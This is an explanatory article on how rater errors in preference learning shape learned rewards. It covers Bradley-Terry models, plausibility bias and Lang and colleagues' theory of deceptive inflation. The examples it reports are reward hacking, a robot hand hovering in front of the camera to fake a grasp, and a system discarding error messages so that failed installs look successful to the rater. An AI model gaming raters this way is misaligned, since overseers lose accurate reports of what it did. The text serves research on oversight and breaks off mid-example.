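# Systematic and random rater error in learning rewards from human preferences

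## How preference learning represents a rater's mistakes

Preference learning means fitting a numerical reward to people's choices between pairs of outputs. Developers use it when nobody can define a good output in code. They then train an AI system to score highly on the fitted reward. The two steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was part of the training of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. People make mistakes when they compare outputs, so any such method has to assume something about what those mistakes look like, and that assumption determines what the system learns from a wrong choice.

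OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example of the difficulty. OpenAI and DeepMind's safety team wanted to train a simulated robot to grasp an object. Raters watched short videos and picked the clip that came closer to the goal. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video, and raters approved. The researchers fixed this particular case by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

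When a rater approves of a robot hand that is only hovering in front of a ball, a learning method could infer that people want the hand to hover there. It could also treat the approval as a slip of attention that more data will correct. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, argue for interpreting the approval according to what the rater believed. If the designers know that the rater thought the robot was gripping the ball, the approval is evidence that gripping the ball is good. The standard method cannot interpret the approval this way because it has only a record of the choice and a model of noise.

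### From choices to a trained system

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out the usual version of preference learning for language models in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a model on human demonstrations and keep a frozen copy as a reference. Raters then compare two responses to the same prompt. The resulting dataset usually contains the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, but not what the rater checked or believed.

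To these choices developers fit a reward model, a function that gives an output a score meant to predict which outputs raters prefer. The link between scores and choices is nearly always the Bradley-Terry model, a rule dating from 1952 under which the log-odds of preferring A to B equal the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

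Here r is the score, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. Fitting means adjusting r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the technical paper behind the robot experiments, applied the rule to clips of one to two seconds, scoring each clip as the sum of the predicted rewards of its moments. Contractors took three to five seconds for an average comparison. They could also mark two clips as equally good or as impossible to compare, and the researchers left the pairs marked impossible to compare out of the data. This last option helps when a rater knows that the video is unclear, but it did not help when a rater was mistakenly sure of having seen a grasp.

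The last step trains the policy, the system's rule for choosing what to do or say. In language models the training raises the expected score and charges a price for moving away from the reference copy:

maximise E[r(output)] − η · KL(policy ‖ reference)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the reference, and η sets how strongly that divergence is penalized. The penalty is useful because the reward model was trained on comparisons of only certain kinds of output, and its scores are less reliable for other kinds.

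Developers can also leave the policy unchanged and use best-of-N, sampling N outputs and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a variant in which developers fine-tune the original model on the top-scoring outputs, and counts it among the most widely used and least documented techniques in the field. A larger N raises the score, but *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that it also raises the risk of reward hacking, where outputs score well without being good. Whichever method developers use, they are optimising against the reward model rather than the rater.

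### One number for all mistakes

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts choices. To turn it into a description of a person, researchers add the assumption that the rater has true values and usually, though not always, acts on them. This is the noisy-rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(G(A) − G(B)))

G is the return, the total value of a trajectory (a whole course of behaviour) according to the rater's own values. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the rater picks the better option. If two trajectories' returns differ by 1, the rater picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 4. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random. Errors become more frequent as the options get closer in value. With a gap of only 0.25, the β = 4 rater picks the better trajectory just 73% of the time.

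Choices alone reveal only the product of β and the value gap, so a careful rater who sees a small difference can produce the same data as a careless rater who sees a large one. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that estimating β separately requires a calibration reward, meaning a set of cases whose values are already known. Most applications set β to 1 instead.

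The formula can be derived from a model in which the rater perceives each option's value with a random disturbance added and picks whichever option then seems higher. If the disturbances follow the standard Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choice probabilities are exactly those of Bradley-Terry. The disturbance does not depend on what the outputs contain, so two pairs with the same gap in value get the same error rate, even if the worse output is obviously bad in one pair and deceptively polished in the other.

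Christiano and colleagues saw one defect in this picture at once. In the formula the chance of a mistake falls towards zero as the gap grows, whereas real raters go on making the occasional blunder however obvious the answer. They therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater responds uniformly at random:

P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 · σ(r(A) − r(B)) + 0.05

A random response is right half the time, so the added error rate never exceeds 5%. The 98% in the example above becomes 93%, and the figure cannot exceed 95% however large the score gap. The constant matters most when fitting the model. Under the plain formula, a single wrong label on a pair with a score gap of 10 adds about 10 to the loss (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label), and the fit will change a good deal to reduce that. With the constant, a wrong label can add no more than about 3. This protects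 the reward from isolated blunders, but it still assumes that a blunder is as likely to favour one output as the other.

### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

If raters do choose this way, see everything the system did, and answer unlimited comparisons, their choice probabilities determine the return of every possible trajectory up to one additive constant. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates this result from *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022). The logistic function never takes the same value twice, so the frequency with which raters prefer trajectory A to trajectory B gives the exact difference between the two returns, G(A) − G(B). Setting any one trajectory's return to zero then determines all the others. Adding a constant to every return doesn't change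 the ranking of policies, so the comparisons determine which policy is best.

This conclusion mostly holds when β is unknown. The returns are then also determined only up to a positive multiple, but multiplying every return by the same positive number does not reorder policies either. It does change the weight of the penalty η relative to the reward.

Mistakes do useful work here. A rater who never erred would reveal only the order of the trajectories, and *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that in some tasks such error-free choices can never show which policies are best. The trouble comes from chance. If a rater ranks A above B and B above C, the ranking does not settle whether a certain B beats an even gamble between A and C. Error rates do settle it, because under the model they measure how far apart the options lie. (The same paper finds another gap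 in the guarantee. Comparisons of short clips conceal a constant added to the reward of every time step, and where an episode can end early or late, that constant can decide whether it pays to linger.)

Preference learning infers how much better one behaviour is than another from how often raters choose the worse one. Random mistakes can therefore help it measure value, but systematic mistakes distort the fitted reward. Suppose a robot hand hovers in front of an object so that, from the camera's angle, it appears to grasp it. If raters prefer this to a visibly failed attempt nine times out of ten, the fitted reward will place the hovering hand 2.2 points higher on the Bradley-Terry scale. A million more comparisons from the same camera angle will only make that estimate more precise.

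### Why the assumption was attractive

The model has succeeded partly because it is convenient. It has one parameter, and Kaufmann and colleagues stress that its closed-form expression also gives a closed-form expression for the gradient needed to train a neural network. The model also satisfies Luce's choice axiom, which means that the relative odds of two options do not change when a third option is added.

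The noisy-rational formula also has a more principled defence. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, start from the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for good enough. They assume only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some amount ε on average. Many patterns of choice would fit that description, so they select the one with maximum entropy, which adds no further information. The solution is the noisy-rational formula, with each ε corresponding to exactly one β. As ε shrinks to zero, β goes to infinity. β is zero if the person does no better than a random pick, and minus infinity if the person reliably picks the worst option.

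The derivation is sound, but it describes what the modeller knows. A modeller who knows only how large the shortfall is should assume nothing about its direction. If the modeller also knows that raters favour confident answers, the principle of maximum entropy yields a different formula. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) has a similar limitation. It derives the rule from axioms about choice and presents the result as a justification for softmax (the noisy-rational formula for any number of options) as a design choice. The axioms may justify building an artificial agent that way, but they are not evidence that people compare answers that way.

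The evidence about people favors the critics of the noisy-rational model. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists framing effects, loss aversion, anchoring and the tendency to misjudge high and low probabilities, all of which push choices in a predictable direction. Lang and colleagues use the noisy-rational model but call it false in practice. They defend it as an optimistic simplification, since they expect the problems they prove under it to be at least as bad with real raters.

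### Random error, systematic error and disagreement

The direction of a random error does not depend on what the outputs contain. For example, a rater might click the wrong button or lose concentration at the end of a shift. A systematic error tends to favour outputs with a particular property, so it recurs across pairs and raters. The approvals of the robot hand were systematic errors, since anyone watching from that angle would think they saw a grasp. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that systematic error can also arise without a visual illusion, if distress among raters who work under the same conditions tilts their labels in a common direction. Its numbers are illustrative and have not yet been measured.

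Honest disagreement about values is different from error. One rater may want a short answer and another a thorough one, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rightly observes that two reasonable annotators may differ. A workable test for telling the two apart is to imagine that the rater learns all the relevant facts. A rater who prefers brevity will still prefer it, but one who approved the hovering hand will withdraw that approval.

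Standard preference data does not show why raters disagree. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B. They may all value A slightly more and choose noisily, they may belong to two camps with firm and opposite tastes, or B may be the better answer because A has a flaw that most of them missed. A Bradley-Terry model fit to that pair gives A a reward 0.41 higher than B's in all three cases. For the case of two camps, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices cannot identify the mix of rater types, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

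Agreement rates also don't help much in telling systematic error from random error. Kaufmann and colleagues collect several, including 73% between researchers judging summaries and about 73% between labellers judging how well a model followed instructions. Two raters would agree that often if each picked the better output 84% of the time and their errors were independent. They would agree just as often if each instead picked the better-looking output 84% of the time, no matter how often that output was actually the worse one.

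Raters often have little to go on except an output's plausibility, which is how correct it looks to someone who has not verified it. Lang and Forré give the example of an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture, where the rater can see every line and still lack the competence to tell whether the proof is correct. The rater must choose anyway. Fluency, confidence and a familiar format often accompany correctness in ordinary life, so relying on them is a sensible guess for someone who cannot check, but it fails when a wrong answer looks like a right one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this failure in a labeller who rewards confidence although the answer is wrong. Other labellers have learned to trust the same signs, so their errors will tend to be in the same direction.

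A higher β describes a rater who more consistently chooses what seems better. It does not rule out systematic error, because raters who are consistently misled by appearances also give consistent labels. A method that judged raters by their consistency would have rated them highly on the pairs with the hovering hand.

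## Which rating errors average out and which are learned as reward

Given enough data, a reward model reproduces the raters' choice probabilities as closely as its formula allows. One can therefore find how a type of rating error affects the learned reward by working out how it changes those probabilities and then fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the changed probabilities.

### Errors that shrink the gaps

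Take a rater who decides in favour of answer X over answer Y with probability P, and then clicks the wrong button with probability e, whatever the answers contain. The record shows X if the rater chose X and clicked correctly, or chose Y and misclicked:

recorded probability of X = (1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = (1 − 2e)P + e

The recorded probability differs from one half by (1 − 2e) times as much as P did. If e is below 0.5, this factor is positive, so the answer that raters favoured before the misclicks still wins most of the recorded comparisons. At e = 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above 0.5 the other answer wins most comparisons. The 10% chance of a random response that Christiano and colleagues assumed corresponds to e = 0.05.

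Misclicks shrink large gaps more than small ones. With e = 0.1, a true gap of 1 point on the Bradley-Terry scale appears as 0.78, a gap of 2 as 1.42 and a gap of 4 as 2.05. No gap can appear larger than 2.2, the log-odds of 90%. The plain Bradley-Terry model cannot fit these labels exactly, because it needs gaps to add up, and two gaps of 1.42 make 2.84 rather than 2.05. When raters compare every pair equally often, misclicks still do not change the ranking, because the model ranks answers by their total wins and misclicks pull every total towards the average by the same factor.

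Rating errors do more harm when raters compare only a few of the possible pairs. Suppose they compare X with M and M with Y, at a true gap of 2 each time, and compare a fourth answer, Z, only with X. The fit places Y 2.83 points below X but can place Z at most 2.2 points below X, so it ranks Z above Y even if Z is much worse. Including e in the formula, as Christiano and colleagues did, removes the problem.

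A lower rationality parameter β has a simpler effect, since it multiplies every gap by the same factor and the fit is exact. Developers who know that β has halved can get the same policy as before by halving the penalty weight η.

Both kinds of error increase the amount of data needed. For two answers of nearly equal value, misclicks with a flip rate of e multiply the number of comparisons needed to tell them apart by about 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10% and 25 at 40%.

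Neural networks can also recover from errors like these. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a classifier still reaches the lowest possible error rate, in the limit of growing data, if fewer than (K − 1)/K of the labels are wrong and the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes. Here K is the number of classes, and the proof assumes that the classifier's estimates converge on the true label probabilities as data grow. A comparison has two classes, so the threshold is one half.

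Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, bound the error rate on new comparisons for a model trained on finite data for a limited number of steps. They represent the examples as two clusters of points on a sphere, one where the first response is better and one where the second is, and flip each label with the same probability. The error rate stays near zero as long as the flip rate is below one half by a margin that shrinks roughly as √(log N / N), where N is the number of examples, so going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 cuts the margin about eightfold. The margin is wider when the points in each cluster are more spread out, so harder distinctions need more data at the same flip rate.

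*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) sets a stricter standard, that training should reach the same parameters even when many labels are wrong, and proves that no existing alignment loss meets it. This is consistent with the other proofs, because a reward with smaller gaps between answers has different parameters even if it ranks every answer correctly.

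Whether correct ranking is enough depends on how developers use the reward. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model need only rank responses in the same order as the true reward, a property they call order consistency. This is right for best-of-N, which picks the highest-scoring response however small its margin. Reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty also uses the size of the differences in reward between responses.

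The guarantee that Sun and colleagues prove requires very accurate raters. With an error tolerance of 0.1, raters must be right about 94% of the time on nearly all pairs, and the reward model must reproduce nearly all of their labels. The reward model is then guaranteed to order a little under 60% of pairs correctly. Real performance may be much better than this lower bound, but the guarantee offers little reassurance about raters who are right only slightly more often than not.

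Sun and colleagues also point out that preference data for reward modelling has little repetition. Raters usually compare a given response with another only once, whereas each of the 130 models on a public chatbot leaderboard took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average, out of a total of more than 1.7 million. A reward model can't average many labels of the same pair, so it has to pool pairs whose answers share features. When the score is a weighted sum of features, the simplest case, fitting Bradley-Terry is the same as logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. A misclick is unrelated to any feature and tends to cancel across similar pairs. If raters err whenever one answer sounds more confident, the regression can pick up confidence as a feature that predicts their choices.

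### An error that fits the model exactly

Suppose a rater responds to an answer's true value G and also to its plausibility q, with a weight b on plausibility:

log-odds of choosing X = G(X) − G(Y) + b(q(X) − q(Y))

Collecting the terms for each answer gives

log-odds of choosing X = [G(X) + b·q(X)] − [G(Y) + b·q(Y)]

This is the Bradley-Terry model with the score G + b·q. It fits the rater's choices perfectly, so no unexplained pattern in the data could alert a developer. Unlimited comparisons reveal G + b·q up to a constant, rather than the return. The learned reward ranks a worse answer above a better one whenever the worse answer's advantage in plausibility, multiplied by b, exceeds its disadvantage in true value.

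A small example shows how different this is from random error. Each answer is either correct or wrong, and either plausible or implausible. The true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of plausibility. Rater A's log-odds of choosing an answer rise by 0.4 if it is correct and by 1.2 if it is plausible. This makes A a noisy-rational rater with β = 0.4 who values plausibility three times as much as correctness. Rater B ignores plausibility and has a 58.5% chance of picking the correct answer in any pair with one correct and one wrong answer. These pairs come in four equally common kinds, depending on which answers are plausible.

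| Correct answer | Wrong answer | Rater A is right | Rater B is right | Correct answer's lead in A's reward | Correct answer's lead in B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Implausible | 83% | 58.5% | 1.6 | 0.34 |
| Implausible | Plausible | 31% | 58.5% | −0.8 | 0.34 |
| Plausible | Plausible | 60% | 58.5% | 0.4 | 0.34 |
| Implausible | Implausible | 60% | 58.5% | 0.4 | 0.34 |

Rater A is also right 58.5% of the time on average, so a developer who measured only accuracy would consider the two raters equally good. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to B's labels gives a weight of 0.34 on correctness (the log-odds of 58.5%) and 0 on plausibility. Fitting it to A's labels gives 0.4 on correctness and 1.2 on plausibility.

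Suppose a system has only two possible answers, one correct but implausible and the other wrong but plausible. The reward learned from B gives the correct answer 0.34 and the wrong one 0, so the system picks the correct answer. The reward learned from A gives them 0.4 and 1.2, so the system picks the wrong one. A's mistakes have added a reward for plausibility, which nobody values, whereas B's have made the reward weaker.

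Sun and colleagues' assumption about raters does not clearly exclude A. They assume that the chance of a correct label is at least one half and depends only on the gap in true value, which is 1 in all four kinds of pair. If this has to hold for each pair, A violates it in the second row of the table. If it only has to hold on average over pairs with the same gap, A satisfies it with 58.5% of labels correct, the same as B.

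### Why the usual checks miss it

More labels only make the wrong estimate more precise, as with the hovering robot hand. The estimated weight on plausibility will usually lie within about 0.2 of 1.2 after 1,000 comparisons by rater A, and within 0.02 after 100,000.

Adding raters helps only if their errors differ. If 101 raters like B choose independently between the correct but implausible answer and the wrong but plausible one, the majority is right about 96% of the time. With 101 raters like A, the majority is right less than 0.01% of the time, although a single rater like A is right 31% of the time.

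Agreement between raters is higher in the biased group. Across the four kinds of pair, two raters like A agree 58% of the time, and two like B agree 51% of the time.

Developers also test a reward model on comparisons held back from training. If the same kind of rater labels them, the test measures how well the model predicts that rater. The reward learned from A predicts 68% of A's held-out labels, while the reward learned from B predicts only 58.5% of B's. But the reward learned from B ranks all four kinds of pair correctly according to the true answers, and the reward learned from A ranks only three correctly. Checking the predicted probabilities would not reveal A's error either, since the model correctly predicts that A will choose the wrong answer 69% of the time in the second row.

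*All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) reports a practical version of this problem in ratings of classroom teaching. Labels that researchers treat as the gold standard contain errors that the usual measures of label quality can miss, and poor labels can also make it hard to tell how good the model is.

Verified answers are a better test, but the test set needs enough pairs in which the wrong answer looks better. Suppose that the correct answer is plausible and the wrong one implausible in 70% of pairs, and that each of the other three kinds of pair makes up 10%. Rater A is now right 73% of the time, and the reward learned from A, with weights unchanged at 0.4 and 1.2, ranks 90% of the pairs correctly. A developer could reasonably conclude that the reward model is good, even though it misranks every pair in which the wrong answer looks better.

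### Flip rates that depend on the content

A constant misclick rate is an extreme case, because some pairs are harder to judge than others. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) object to methods that assume a single flip rate for a whole dataset. In their model, a rater first forms a preference that follows Bradley-Terry, and an outside influence then reverses the label with a probability that can differ from pair to pair. The formula is the same as for misclicks, except that each pair has its own flip probability e. A pair with an e of 0.5 contributes nothing to training. If e is above 0.5, the corrected training signal reverses, and the method treats the rejected answer as the preferred one.

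Rater A can also be described this way, as a perfect judge whose labels flip 17% of the time on the first kind of pair in the table, 69% on the second and 40% on the other two. The average is 41.5%, the same as B's flip rate. The 69% flip rate on the second kind of pair reverses the learned order.

Even if the flip rate stays below one half on every pair, so that raters choose the better answer more often than not, the fitted reward can rank answers wrongly. Suppose a perfect judge's labels flip 5% of the time when the correct answer is the more plausible one, 48% when it is the less plausible one, and 45% when both answers are plausible or both are implausible. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these four comparisons gives a weight of 0.66 on correctness and 1.01 on plausibility, so a wrong but plausible answer scores about 0.35 higher than a correct but implausible one.

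The fit is a compromise because the model cannot match all of these win rates at once. Correctness alone wins only 55% of comparisons, so the model can account for the 95% only by giving plausibility a large weight. That weight counts against the correct answer in the 52% case. A more flexible reward model would not avoid this, since giving each of the four kinds of answer its own free score leads to the same result. The model is misspecified because it assumes that one score per answer can explain every comparison.

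A correction with a single flip rate below one half won't fix rater A's labels, because it moves every recorded probability further from one half and so can't raise the 31% above it. Xu and colleagues prove that correcting each pair by its own flip rate recovers the reward that clean labels would have given, with unlimited data and accurate flip rates. They also prove that their procedure for learning the flip rates converges quickly, but that proof assumes that the model already predicts the true preferences, which is what the accurate flip rates were needed to achieve.

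Their choice of features also makes a bias like A's hard to model. They predict the flip rate from quantities such as the average length of the two responses and the absolute difference in length, which stay the same if the responses swap places. If a developer described plausibility in the same way, the first two rows of the table would look identical, because each has one plausible and one implausible answer. The method would have to assign them similar flip rates, although A's are 17% and 69%. To tell the rows apart, it would need a feature that indicates which answer is correct.

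### Choices do not separate values from biases

How often raters choose a response does not show why they chose it, and neither does the whole learned reward. From A's choices, a developer can recover weights of 0.4 for correctness and 1.2 for plausibility. But any guess about what A values will reproduce those choices exactly if the rest of the reward is counted as bias.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove in a general setting that a person's behaviour alone doesn't determine their reward. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, a function that turns a reward into behaviour and includes all of the person's rationality, irrationality and bias. Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, since one can always define a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. Even complete knowledge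 of how the person behaves in every situation therefore doesn't narrow down the reward. They also prove that, whatever policy an AI system adopts to serve the person, its shortfall under some reward consistent with the evidence is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

That much is unsurprising, because the observer has assumed nothing about planners. A natural reply is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward, and they show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

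- The person values nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person values exactly the actions taken and is perfectly rational.
- The person values avoiding exactly those actions and is perfectly anti-rational, always picking the worst option.

Reversing the signs of both the true reward and the true planner also gives an explanation about as long as the true one, so we can't even use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their opposite.

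The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the true explanation is very short. The final step is a conjecture that the true explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. The paper supports this by noting that a realistic account of human bias contains a lot of numerical detail, such as why anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number on a judgement) seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also notes that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that one person's answer can change with the order of the questions.

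The example of rater A is enough to show that the simpler explanation can be wrong. "A values correctness and plausibility" is shorter than "A values correctness and has a bias towards plausibility", but it is wrong. A developer who rejects it is relying on what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a belief about values or rationality that can't be learned from observation. People constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree, so they must share many such assumptions.

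In the example, the developer only needs to know that plausibility has no value. They can then remove its weight of 1.2, which leaves a weight of 0.4 on correctness. This is more than the 0.34 from B's labels, so A's labels would be more informative. Real cases are harder because some of what makes an answer plausible also has value. Readers benefit from clear prose, for example, so a developer who removed the whole weight on clarity would remove part of what people want.

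### Heavy label noise and predictable errors

Experiments on image classification suggest that neural networks can learn well despite many random labelling errors. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. About 11 in every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 expected if all the labels were random. The best network still reached 91% accuracy on correctly labelled test images. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, accuracy stayed above 85% with ten random labels for each correct one.

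Their explanation is that random labels push the network in conflicting directions and roughly cancel, while the few correct labels all push the same way. The more random labels there are per correct one, the more correct labels the network needs. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, they needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty.

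Rolnick and colleagues also tested 20 noisy labels for each correct one with the wrong labels concentrated on particular classes, such as the digits that a network most easily confuses. Performance stayed close to that under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one. This result does not by itself show that a bias among raters does little damage unless it is overwhelming.

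Eliezer Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best predictor of their ratings therefore predicts the errors too, and gives high scores to outputs that cause people to err. He concludes that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the people giving them.

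Commenters on *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, an online dialogue between the hopeful Simplicia and the pessimistic Doomimir, debated the two positions. One side argued that a mistake that affects a fixed share of labels and always goes to the same wrong class is easy to describe, so if Yudkowsky were right, accuracy should fall steadily as such mistakes become more common. The other side said these experiments do not cover the cases that worry Yudkowsky, because the correct label was always at least as common as any wrong one.

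The two-rater example supports the second side. With rater B, the correct answer gets the most votes on every kind of pair, and more data recovers the right order, as the image experiments would suggest. With rater A, the correct answer gets the most votes on three kinds of pair but not on the fourth. Rolnick and colleagues increased the label noise only until the most common wrong label was as frequent as the correct one. Beyond that point, a network that still learns the most common label will learn the wrong answer.

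Accuracy also depends only on which label the network gives the highest probability. A network that gives the right digit 55% and a wrong one 45% scores the same as one that is certain. A reward model, however, converts those percentages into the size of the gap between two answers' rewards. Suppose a rater's weights are 0.4 for correctness and 0.2 for plausibility. This rater is right more often than not on all four kinds of pair, so a classifier trained on the labels would always pick the right answer. A reward model trained on them would still learn the 0.2 weight for plausibility. If answers can be partly correct, a plausible answer that is only two-thirds correct will then outscore an implausible one that is fully correct. Biases too weak to change any majority in the training data can therefore still change which new answer scores highest.

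Yudkowsky's claim also depends on what the reward model can detect. If it could detect correctness but not plausibility, A's labels would give correctness a weight of 0.34, the same as B's, and the bias would average out. If it could detect only plausibility, A's labels would give plausibility a weight of 1.16, and B's would give it zero. The second case seems the more realistic danger, because language models can easily detect length, tone and confidence but may be unable to check whether a proof is valid.

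If a model can recognise both correctness and plausibility, training strongly favours using both, because adding plausibility raises the model's accuracy in predicting A's labels from 58.5% to 68%. Stopping training early would not prevent this. If both weights start at zero, the first training step moves the weight on plausibility about one and a half times as far as the weight on correctness.

The example does not support the part of Yudkowsky's conclusion about lethality. It shows a system choosing a wrong answer that looks right. How much harm this causes depends on what the answer is used for and how hard the system searches for such answers.

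## What is learned from a rater who sees only part of the system's behaviour

Rater A's bias towards plausible answers was an assumption. Lang and colleagues show how a similar bias can arise in a rater who reasons sensibly but does not see everything the system did. In their main examples, a system with access to the full state of a user's computer installs software on it, and the rater judges the work by reading only a log. The system can use some commands that keep failures out of the log.

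### From the rater's belief to the learned return

A trajectory s is a sequence of states, and each state produces an observation. The rater sees only the resulting sequence of observations, o, which in these examples is the log. The rater's belief B(s | o) assigns a probability to each trajectory that might lie behind the log. The rater then values the log at the expected return under that belief:

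V(o) = sum over all trajectories s of B(s | o) · G(s)

To choose between two logs, the rater follows the noisy-rational rule with V in place of G:

P(o preferred to o′) = σ(β(V(o) − V(o′)))

The rater still cares about what really happened but has to guess at it. Their belief about what happened can be any probability distribution. They might form it by Bayes' rule, starting from a prior belief about how such systems usually behave, but the main theorems do not require this.

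Standard RLHF takes no account of the guess. It applies the same rule to the trajectories themselves, as if the rater had seen them, and looks for a return G̃ that reproduces the choices. With unlimited comparisons, the two versions of the rule must agree on the log-odds of every choice, which gives

G̃(s) − G̃(s′) = V(O(s)) − V(O(s′))

where O(s) is the log that trajectory s produces. As with full observation, this determines G̃ up to a constant. The method has learned V(O(s)), which Lang and colleagues call G_obs. It is the return as it looks to the rater, and all trajectories with the same log receive the same value.

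This derivation needs deterministic observations, meaning that a given trajectory always produces the same log. If one trajectory could produce several logs, the recorded choice frequencies would be averages over those logs, and the log-odds of an average probability generally differ from the average of the log-odds.

J(π) is the average true return of a policy π, and J_obs(π) is the average of its apparent return, G_obs. Developers want a high J, but training on the learned return raises J_obs. The two are equal for a given policy if the rater knows exactly which policy is at work, knows how the environment behaves and applies Bayes' rule perfectly. Such a rater still misjudges individual trajectories, but the errors cancel when averaged over the policy's behaviour. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic, but it helps to locate the problem, because training can move the policy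 towards behaviour that the rater does not expect.

### Overestimation, underestimation and the theorem

For each trajectory, the rater's valuation can be too high or too low. Lang and colleagues define two errors, of which at least one is always zero:

overestimation error E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

underestimation error E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Averaging over the trajectories that a policy produces gives the policy's own overestimation and underestimation errors. With these they define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

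- A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error than the reference policy and also a higher J_obs.
- A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy and also a lower J.

Deceptive inflation does not require an intention to deceive. Lang and colleagues follow Park and colleagues in defining deception as systematically causing false beliefs for the sake of something other than the truth. Here the aim is a higher score. For example, a system could take money where the rater cannot see it and later deposit it in plain view, or it could turn a camera away.

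Overjustification is named after a psychological effect in which people come to depend on outside rewards to keep working. Correcting a rater's underestimate is usually welcome, so the definition counts it as overjustification only when the true return falls. The paper gives the example of a doctoral student who meets a supervisor for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest on next steps, but spends the full hour going through that work in detail. This leaves the supervisor better informed but makes the meeting less useful.

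The main theorem connects these definitions to training when observations are deterministic. If a policy maximises J_obs but is not truly optimal, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to any truly optimal policy that does not maximise J_obs.

The proof is short. For every trajectory, E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G, whichever way the rater errs. Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

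average E⁺ − average E⁻ = J_obs − J

The policy that RLHF selects has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly optimal policy, so J_obs − J is larger. Because this difference equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error, overestimation must rise, underestimation must fall, or both. A rise in overestimation together with the higher J_obs is called deceptive inflation, and a fall in underestimation together with the lower J is called overjustification.

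The same argument works for any two policies if one has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the other, so the result applies even if training does not reach the optimum. Lang and colleagues also extend the argument to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, because DPO implicitly fits the same return.

The theorem classifies failures but does not predict how large or how common they are. It also does not imply that the selected policy looks better than it is. Suppose two actions worth 3 and −100 produce the same log, and two others worth 2 and 1 produce a different one. A rater who considers all four equally likely values the first log at −48.5 and the second at 1.5. Training then favours the second log and misses the action worth 3, which the rater cannot distinguish from the one worth −100. At best, training selects the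 action worth 2, which is better than it looks but still the wrong choice. Conversely, Lang and colleagues give a case in which the best policy looks better than it is. A developer who measured only how far raters overrate a system would therefore not know whether it had learned the right behaviour.

Policies can also mislead raters about events that the policies did not cause. In another of the paper's examples, some episodes start in a bad state. The policy could then earn some reward by passing through a second state, but the rater could tell from the resulting log that the episode had started badly. RLHF can select a policy that forgoes this reward so that the episode might appear to have started well.

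### Hiding error messages

One of the two main examples concerns the installation of CUDA, Nvidia's software for general computing on graphics cards. The system first has to install the graphics drivers, which is worth 1. It can then do one of three things:

- stop
- install CUDA with normal logging, which records both success and failure
- install CUDA with an extra instruction that discards error messages, so that the log records a success but not a failure

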